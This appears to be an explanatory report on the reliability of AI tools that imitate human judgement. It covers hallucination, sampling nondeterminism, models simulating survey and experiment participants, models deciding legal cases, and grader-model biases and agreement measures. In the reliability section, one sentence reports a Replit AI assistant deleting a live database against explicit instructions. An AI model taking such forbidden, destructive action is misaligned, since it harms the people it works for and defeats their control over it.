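# The reliability of AI tools that imitate human judgement, and the gap between fluent and accurate output

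## What these tools are and what reliability means

A language model, the core of every chatbot, is a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. People now give chatbots and similar tools work that used to call for a person's judgement, such as answering questions, marking essays, giving advice, rating news sites and standing in for the public in surveys. The tools write well, but how often they are right, and how anyone could tell, are separate questions that worry the people who use them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in a worldwide study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude.

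OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a small, typical failure. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of team member Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. They asked for his birthday and got three different dates, also all wrong. Every reply sounded confident, so a person who had asked only once would have had no reason to suspect an error.

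### How developers make a chatbot

Developers begin by collecting an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and cutting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the next stage, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token a little more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, reports that this process uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

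A pretrained model has learned grammar, style and many facts from its training text. OpenAI points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns what is true only indirectly, from what people tend to write, and this works much better for regular patterns such as spelling than for arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday.

At this stage the model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good replies, and they also collect human ratings of its replies and reward the kind that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result, they reward replies that pass the check. Unlike these checks, which reward correct results directly, human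 ratings reward whatever the rater took to be good.

The product that people use contains more than the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and access to the web. Many such systems use retrieval, which means they fetch documents that the model can base its answer on. Two products with the same model can therefore differ in how often they are right, and test results for the model alone may not apply to either.

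### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot composes its reply one token at a time. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2% (the figures are invented). The software draws one token at random according to these odds, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text until the reply is complete. About eight users in a hundred would read that the capital is Sydney, in a sentence as smooth as the correct one. No step in this loop looks anything up unless the product adds retrieval. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, a guide for researchers, states that a fluent and confident output can still be wrong because the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

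Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that governs how often the less probable tokens come up. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same question often still yields different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

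The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. If the two most likely tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model chooses, and the replies diverge from there. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test for a job that had taken 26.

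That repair makes replies repeatable, and for some purposes, such as scientific experiments, this is worth a good deal. It does nothing for their truth. If the most probable continuation is wrong, the repaired system will give the wrong answer every time. (Nor does variation always signal an error. Queens is part of New York City, so the two versions of Feynman's birthplace do not even conflict.)

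Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such steps wrongly answered "sugar cube" and gave a fluent line-by-line defence, claiming that a sugar cube is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model with a chain of thought considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans before correctly answering "coffee bean".

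### What "imitating human judgement" covers

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes a well-known trick question from psychology: how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark? People readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. How a language model should answer depends on the job it is doing.

One job of these tools is to predict what people would choose or say. Researchers use language models as simulated participants, which answer surveys or take part in experiments in place of people. A good simulated participant should match people's mistakes too, so if 80% of people fall for the Moses question, it should fall for it about 80% of the time.

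Another job is to carry out an expert's evaluation, such as marking an exam, screening job applications or scoring the output of another AI system. A grader model is a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the field (LLM stands for large language model). A grader model should mark a pupil's answer of "two" wrong even if a tired teacher would let it through, because the standard is correctness. Researchers often measure agreement with human experts instead, because they have nothing better to compare with, but agreement indicates correctness only as far as the experts are right.

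Another job, and the one most people have in mind when they open a chatbot, is to answer as a knowledgeable person would. The right reply to the trick question is that Noah took the animals, preferably with a pointer to the passage in Genesis. A user who asks because she doesn't know the answer can't judge the reply just by reading it, so the standard for this job is evidence she can check.

Doing one of these jobs well is weak evidence that a model can do the others. For example, a model that always spots the Moses trick would be a useful reference tool but a poor stand-in for the public, because many people miss it.

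### Fluent, plausible, true, verified

A sentence is fluent if it is grammatical and reads easily, whether or not it is true. "Microscopic bees power computers" is fluent and false. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors, reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears with search results, presented this claim as fact and cited an April Fool's joke for it. Plausibility is how well a claim fits what the reader already believes. Few people would find the claim about bees plausible, so it would harm few. A wrong birthday is more of a problem because one date is as plausible as another.

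A sentence can also be true without anyone having good reason to rely on it. Suppose a chatbot with no information about a woman says her birthday is 10 September and happens to be right, a chance of about 1 in 365. The statement is fluent, plausible and true, but it is not yet a verified claim, meaning one that somebody has checked against evidence that does not depend on how the text sounds. A birth certificate would verify it, but a second confident reply from the same chatbot would not. The presence of a citation is not enough either, as the bee example shows.

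A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents without any sign of doubt. A wrong date introduced with "I'm not certain, but it may be" is only an error, not a hallucination, because the reader has a warning. An abstention is a reply that gives no answer, either by declining the question or by stating that the model does not know.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". A footnote in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the objection that "hallucination" and another alternative, "fabrication", attribute human characteristics to software. The objection is fair, but "confabulation" is also a term from human psychology, where it means filling gaps in memory with invented material.

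The bigger problem with "confabulation" is that people use it to mean different things. NIST includes outputs that depart from the user's prompt or contradict something earlier in the conversation. *ReFACT* (2025), a test of whether models can spot scientific errors, reserves the word for fluent and coherent text with a subtle mistake, such as "your RNA" where the original had "your DNA". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* narrows it to errors that persist whatever the settings or the wording of the prompt. "Hallucination" is also used somewhat loosely, but it is the word most readers will meet.

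### Accuracy, consistency, validity, calibration and reliability

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, so it does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, the older model would score −51 over a hundred questions and the newer one −4. A test question has an open rubric if it states how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored.

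Two tools with the same accuracy can also fail in different patterns. Suppose each tool attempts ten tasks ten times and succeeds in 80 of the 100 attempts. The first succeeds every time at eight of the tasks and fails every time at the other two. The second succeeds at each task eight times out of ten. Only the first is consistent, meaning it gives the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Its owner can find the two tasks it fails and give them to a person. The second tool's owner has no such simple fix, because any of the ten tasks may fail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the second tool gets a given task right three times in a row is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

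Consistency can't show that a tool measures the right thing. Imagine a grader model that gives the same essay 8 out of 10 on every one of ten runs, but does so because the essay is long; a better essay of half the length gets 4 every time. The scores are perfectly consistent and have no validity, which is the degree to which a judgement or test measures what it is meant to measure. (Engineers use the related word "validation" for something broader. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) it means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use.)

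Real cases are less clear-cut than the essay. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models, all since superseded, classify 2,302 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, a third of which GPT-4o mini marked unreliable, probably in part because NewsGuard also considers things a homepage may not reveal, such as a site's policy on corrections. The models could match many of NewsGuard's verdicts without seeing everything it had assessed, so their high agreement on unreliable sites is weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

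Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them should be right; if only 60 are, it is overconfident. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. A model that gives every answer 20% confidence and gets 20 out of 100 right is perfectly calibrated, and a user who sees the confidence figure will know to check the answers.

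Reliability is the broadest of these terms. NIST quotes an engineering standard that defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues drew four questions from how aviation, nuclear power and the car industry treat reliability: whether a system repeats its successes, withstands small changes, signals when it is likely to fail, and keeps the harm from its errors bounded.

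Two tools can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. Suppose two customer-service tools each handle 90 out of 100 requests correctly. The first does just as well when customers write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". It reports low confidence on nine of its ten failures, and its worst failure causes a duplicate email. The second handles only 70 correctly when the wording changes, reports high confidence on every request, and in one of its failures deletes a customer's records. In a real case of this kind, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

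Rabanser and colleagues scored 15 models on these qualities, testing them as agents, which take actions such as changing data as well as producing text. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved only slightly. The researchers kept harm out of the overall reliability score because an average would make a system that behaves safely 99% of the time look fine even if the remaining 1% were catastrophic.

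## How closely models reproduce human choices

An experiment on people takes recruitment, payment and often weeks of waiting, while a language model can fill in the same questionnaire in seconds. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists the attractions of simulated participants for researchers: cheap trial runs, designs that would otherwise need an unmanageable number of recruits, and access to kinds of people missing from the usual volunteer pools. A company with twenty slogans to compare could likewise test them all on simulated customers overnight and pay for a real survey of only the best two.

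People use simulations to predict choices they haven't observed, such as how customers would respond to a higher price or what a different group of customers would choose. They have to assume that the model's choices will change as people's would when the situation changes. Checking whether the model agrees with people on questions they have already answered is easy, but agreement there is only weak evidence for that assumption.

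*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how a program can predict most human choices without behaving like a person. People choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, and at some point the machines swap odds without warning. A program that nearly always predicts "the same choice as last time" will be right on most trials, because people tend to stay with a machine that pays. But it misses the moment when they switch, which is what the experiment is meant to study. If the program plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same machine.

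A plausible account of why people chose as they did doesn't show that a model can explain their decisions. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it, and argues that each needs its own evidence. A program can write a convincing reason knowing only what someone chose. A better test is to change the situation in a way that should alter the choice if the explanation is right, and see whether it does.

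### The St. Petersburg game

In this old puzzle, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and the prize keeps doubling. The expected value, which is the average win over a very large number of games, is the sum of each prize times its probability:

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite, and a player who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play. People offer only small amounts, which is fairly sensible, since half of all games pay just $2.

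Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, the median bid was $10 and 26 models gave a finite sum. At temperature 0, the median was $20 and 25 models gave a finite sum. So far the models look about as cautious as people.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2²⁰ dollars (about $1 million) for a player who gets no heads at all. Each toss still adds $1 to the expected value, and the run of 20 tails adds another $1, for a total of $21. This game is slightly worse than the original because it cuts off the largest prizes, so someone who would pay $10 for the original has no reason to pay more for the short version. Yet at the higher temperature, 26 of the 28 models fell into the category for bids of exactly $21,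 which also includes infinite or impossible bids. A typical model bid about twice as much for the short version as for the original.

Huang and colleagues did not establish why. The models may bid the expected value when it is a usable number, and otherwise give the kind of modest sum that people usually name. The results of other changes to the prompt fit this explanation. When the prompt gave the player $10,000 and 100 games, so that the player could afford at most $100 a game, about half the models bid $100. When it gave the player a job as a sorter of farm produce, a nurse or a computer systems manager, the bids should have risen with income, but did so in only four models at temperature 0 and six at 0.7.

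The researchers tested 28 models on four kinds of change, for a total of 112 cases. At temperature 0, adding the words "Imagine you are a human" raised the number of cases they classed as human-like from 13 to 27, but 73 stayed in the same non-human category.

The study's main weakness is that no people took part. Huang and colleagues took their definition of "human-like" from earlier research, and it is sometimes too strict. A person who offered $10 for both the full game and the short one would fail, though there is nothing odd about that. The exact counts therefore deserve some caution, but the jump to $21 is harder to dismiss. The researchers call for a follow-up in which people answer the same prompts.

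### Gambles and shopping

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 360 Americans and 20 models the same choices between pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, and how they presented the odds. For example, they might state a 70% chance of $100 directly or show a list of 20 past results, 15 of them $100. They compared the models' choices with the people's and with those of an imaginary player who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

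The study measured the resemblance between two sets of choices by correlation, which is 1 when they rise and fall together across conditions and 0 when they are unrelated. Among the seven leading models in the main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the closest to people, at 0.42. The models built for step-by-step reasoning had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an imaginary agent that always maximises its payoff, whereas people's correlation with it was 0.14. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of this difference.

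Ordinary conversational models were further from the payoff maximiser, but they were still not good substitutes for people, because their choices depended much more than people's on the order of the options and on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. The study used variations of only three pairs of gambles, which the researchers chose partly because people depart from payoff maximisation on them, so 0.42 is not a general measure of how closely these models match human choices.

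In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 models on shopping decisions. Across 140,000 trials, the models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a plain and a fancy jar of jam. A sentence before each question set the scene, for example by describing the purchase as a small treat or a routine replacement, or by describing a shop page that featured staff picks or was sorted by price. Every model chose the premium product more often in the treat-like settings, on average more than twice as often. People also choose premium products more often in such settings.

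The researchers tested the theory that people shift their choices because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. To see whether models do too, they made small changes to the prices and descriptions and measured how the choices responded. They could do this for ten models, each with five kinds of scene-setting. In 26% of these combinations, the model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 12% it moved the wrong way on both, and in the rest it moved the right way on only one. Four models could also reason before answering. When they did, all four showed the human pattern, but only if the prompt more or less told them how to think about the purchase.

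This matters to a shop that wants to set prices. A simulation might correctly show that presenting jam as a treat sells more of the fancy kind, and still be wrong about how many buyers the shop would lose by raising the price. (Here too the human side of the comparison comes from theory and earlier experiments, because no people answered these particular questions.)

### Variety and learning

A simulated group can have a realistic average without resembling a group of people. In one standard experiment, four players each get 20 tokens a round. They can keep their tokens or put them in a common pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. A contributed token earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to its giver, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. People typically start by giving about half, then give less in later rounds.

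Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Raising the temperature made the opening contributions more varied, somewhat closer to the variety in a human group. Over ten rounds, however, contributions stayed level or rose regardless of model size, which a researcher looking only at the first round would have missed.

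These models are small and old by current standards, and Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round of such games. Failure to adapt may therefore be limited to some models.

Evidence from larger models also suggests that they vary too little. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a potion-brewing game where players chose which of six potions to work on. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then practise them in turn, and they differed considerably from one another. Most of the models either kept returning to a potion they had already solved or did badly throughout. GPT-5 did better than people while it could choose its own potions, but did much worse on a surprise test of all six.

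The researchers ran each model 50 times and found that its runs varied little. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the university students in the original experiment made little difference. Gemini came closest to people, with a similar preference for easy potions, but even its runs did not cover the range of human scores.

### Centaur, a model trained on people's choices

Most of the models described so far are assistants, and nobody trained them to choose as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model they trained to do this, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The training rewarded the model only for predicting what the participants chose.

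The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choices these people made, against 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These figures are geometric means, converted from the logarithmic scores in the paper. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison.

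The model also did well on material that was new to it. It beat the specialised models at predicting choices in a familiar task with a new story (magic carpets in place of spaceships) and in a gambling task with a new number of options. It beat the original Llama on logic problems too, although its training had included no experiments on logical reasoning.

The researchers then had Centaur play whole experiments with its own earlier choices as input. In a task about when to explore unfamiliar options, it scored 54.1 on average, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, its runs showed the same mix of learning strategies as the human participants did. This is the best evidence so far that a model can reproduce both a population's average behaviour and some of its variety.

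Namazova and colleagues got less encouraging results when they ran Centaur by itself. In the task with the two slot machines, Centaur adjusted to the swap less than the original Llama did, and in some runs it never switched at all. The standard here was an established mathematical model of learning, not human data. In the exploration task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. It therefore missed a pattern that the task is designed to measure, though this does not flatly contradict Binz and colleagues, who compared average scores and a general measure of exploration. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people.

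Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses task instructions. They took four tasks on which it had done especially well and replaced the instructions with one to always output the letter J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices badly, since the real participants never received it. Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did on all four tasks. It did worse than with the original instructions, so they had some effect, but much of its success must come from patterns in the rest of the text, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate choices. Those patterns are of little use for predicting how people would respond to new instructions.

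Other critics object to Centaur as an account of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025) writes in *Science* that it could recall more digits and respond faster than people can. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. That objection is serious for psychologists but matters less to a firm that only wants forecasts. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modelling how they fold. Centaur's poor results when it plays by itself are a bigger worry for practical uses.

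Its training data also did not link the same person's choices across different experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) published data from about 600 people who had each done several of 12 tasks, such as gambling, sorting objects and sharing money. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

To test how much the personal information helped, researchers replaced each person's choices with someone else's. On tasks about risk and delay, the typical probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer fell from roughly 45% to 42%. On tasks about categories and estimates, it hardly changed. A person's behaviour in one task therefore helps only slightly in predicting their behaviour in another. The model's advantage over a smaller, retrained version of Centaur shrank on tasks missing from its training.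 In one gambling task, the model's predictions covered a narrower range than people's actual results.

### Two ways to fail

In a guessing game that economists often use, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0. People's first guesses cluster around 37, so a model that guesses 0 simulates them poorly even though its reasoning is correct. A guess of 90 would be a reasoning error, because two-thirds of the average can never exceed 67.

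Teo makes this distinction in *Divergent Minds*, a review of 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games. More capable models can find strategic answers that weaker ones miss, but they may also find them more often when people would not. In one comparison, one player proposed how to split a sum and the other could refuse, leaving both with nothing. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers below about 30%. Models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical answer than to what people do. The $21 bids and the reasoning models that maximised their payoffs almost perfectly look like examples of the same problem.

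Teo's argument that a text predictor lacks whatever makes people depart from the strategic answer, at least in well-known games, seems too strong. Centaur predicted people better after its developers trained it on human choices, and Ge and colleagues found that larger models were generally closer than smaller ones to both people and the payoff maximiser. Training that rewards correct answers probably pulls models away from human behaviour more than size or ability do in themselves. That training is useful for a grader model, which has to be accurate, but a developer who wants a better simulated participant needs more data on what people do.

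### What a simulated survey can tell its user

Suppose a firm prompts a model to play 1,000 customers, and 62% of them say they would buy a jar of jam at $6. The firm has learned only how this model answers this prompt. The usual margin of error for 1,000 answers, about three percentage points, measures how much the result might change if the firm ran the model again, not how far the model's answers are from those of real customers. Generating 100,000 simulated answers would not reduce that difference.

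The exercise can still help the firm choose which ideas to test on people, and it may expose a confusing question or raise an objection that nobody at the firm had thought of. But the firm should not report the 62% as public opinion, treat the spread of answers as a sign of how divided its customers are, or assume that the simulation will correctly predict what happens at $7. Sun and colleagues accept that models have become better at predicting human behaviour, but they give a similar warning about using changes in a model's choices to test claims about people.

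Before relying on the simulation, the firm would need to put the same questions, in the same words, to a random sample of its actual customers. Some should see a price of $6 and others $7, because the decision depends on the difference. The firm should then compare the full range of answers as well as the averages, and check whether the simulated customers react to the higher price as the real ones do. The results must also be new, since a model may have learned published ones in training. If the simulated and real answers match, the firm has some reason to trust the simulation about a price of $6.50 for the same jam and the same customers. It would have to repeat the comparison for a new product or another country.

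## Models in the role of judge and grader

A model that simulates a study participant should make the same mistakes people make, but a model that acts as a judge or examiner should avoid mistakes. People often disagree, though, about what counts as a mistake in those jobs. Courts are a useful place to start because legal scholars had already run experiments on real judges and could give a model the same cases.

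Most US federal judges said in surveys that they use AI in some capacity, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. One appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the point did not decide the case.

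### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn had US federal judges decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a precedent, meaning an earlier court decision on the same point, supported the ruling under appeal, and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the case. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

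The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. Anyone who read only these opinions would have thought that the judges had decided the case on the law. Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of the precedent, but the difference between the defendants is large.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that judges (31, by their count) had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students in the earlier experiment had behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, but none worked. They call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who follows the legal rules and disregards everything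 else.

In his lecture, Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, rather than what actually influences judges. The written reasons in the original experiment fit this explanation well, because a model could not have learned from them that sympathy played any part. Post-training may also matter, since developers have good reason to discourage decisions that depend on how likeable someone is. GPT-4o therefore simulated these judges poorly, but on this point it came closer to what the law requires of them.

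### Which state's law applies

The pair's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a case that has a legally correct answer. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. The judges had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. Some had to apply a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had to apply a standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute governs. This required them to weigh several connections, such as where the people involved live.

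GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, about as often as if they had picked between the two states at random. The judges' figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way because there were so few of them, but it fits Klerman and Spamann's original finding of at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges' decisions.

*Silicon Formalism* uses the original experiment's definition of an error as a departure from the law. It also warns that a departure may be legitimate, because a standard gives judges discretion to reach a result that a surface reading of the law would not suggest. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so a judge who always follows the plain reading will sometimes reach a result that nobody intended. Posner noted in his lecture that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them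 as judges.

This defence of discretion is reasonable in general, but it applies poorly to the 61 judges because they also departed from the law under the rule, which left them almost nothing to weigh. In *Law matters less than we thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. That looks more like habit than careful discretion. The judges also did not favour the more sympathetic party, though they leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs.

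GPT-5's perfect score also covers very little of what judges do. The experiment tested a narrow technical question in one kind of dispute, and the model did not have to assess whether any witness was honest. Models have been much less reliable on the meaning of words in statutes and contracts, the kind of question the trampoline raised. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

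Even a perfectly consistent model's answer may depend more on who developed it than on the law. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Lawyers have long disagreed on this question, but a client's advice would depend on which of these models the firm had bought, and would rarely vary with either one.

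*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises an objection that would apply even if models made fewer errors. It argues that people accept a judge's opinion as legitimate because it represents a principled path from the legal sources to a conclusion, and that a model's fluent text has no such reasoning behind it. Posner also doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' stated reasons did not account for their decisions either, which weakens the contrast with people. But a human judge works within a system of appeals and public criticism, and it would be hard to fit a model into that system in the same way.

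### Judges with an AI assistant

A court can also leave the decision to the judge and use a model for research and drafting. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested this in *Courts of Tomorrow*, a study in Pakistan. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT, which retrieves material from Pakistani rulings and statutes, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received the tool and training in its use, another received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only the general course.

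Judges who received the specific training used the tool four times as much as those who took the general course. Districts with more of these trained judges also resolved more cases. A district with the median share of them resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average. The judges did not report spending more time on research or administrative work.

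The trial is strong evidence that the tool helped courts clear cases, but much weaker evidence on whether they decided them correctly. Appeals fell slightly, but a losing party may accept a wrong decision because an appeal costs too much. Scores for the quality of the judges' writing also rose slightly, but they came from a language model. Although experts had validated the model, a well-written judgment can still be wrong.

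The chat logs show that training led judges to use AI more for tasks such as improving or summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where Mehmood and colleagues consider errors more likely and answers harder to verify.

### How a grader model works

The writing score in the Pakistani trial came from a grader model. Companies use such models to check their own products, and many benchmarks depend on them because human raters are slow and expensive.

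Suppose a phone company wants to know which of two chatbots explains a bill better. Its software sends the grader a prompt containing instructions to act as an impartial judge, criteria such as correctness and clarity, a customer's question, and the two replies, labelled A and B. The grader generates a verdict of A, B or tie, sometimes with a few sentences of reasons. The software extracts the verdict, repeats the process for several hundred other questions and counts the wins. This method is called pairwise comparison. In pointwise scoring, the grader rates one reply at a time, for example from 1 to 10.

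The grader produces its verdict token by token, like any other reply, so parts of the prompt unrelated to quality can affect the verdict. It may favour whichever reply comes first (or second). A developer can detect this by swapping the replies and asking again, since an unbiased grader should still pick the same text. A grader may also favour the longer reply even if the extra sentences add nothing.

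A grader may also favour text that it wrote itself. This bias would matter a lot to a company that uses its own model to compare its products with a competitor's, but it is difficult to separate from other biases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that on 21 of 29 tasks GPT-4o-mini usually preferred reply A, and interpreted this as a preference for the first reply. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the A replies, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own text could explain part of the result.

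### Agreement beyond chance

Developers usually check a grader by counting how often it agrees with people. That percentage can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two teachers mark the same 100 essays as pass or fail, and each passes 80. Both pass 70 of the essays and both fail 10, so they agree on 80. If each had passed 80% of the essays at random, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% on average and failed 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would still have agreed on 68%.

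Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If a colleague passes 80 of 100 essays, a teacher who passes all 100 without reading them will agree with the colleague on 80, but their kappa will be 0.

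Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If each teacher had passed only half the essays and they had still agreed on 80%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6. Kappas from tests with different mixes of verdicts are therefore not directly comparable.

### A test of 21 graders

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 grader models. One of their tests was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of chatbot replies for which human experts had picked the better reply or declared a tie. The graders' raw agreement with the experts was 79% to 85%, but kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well graders tell good replies from bad ones.

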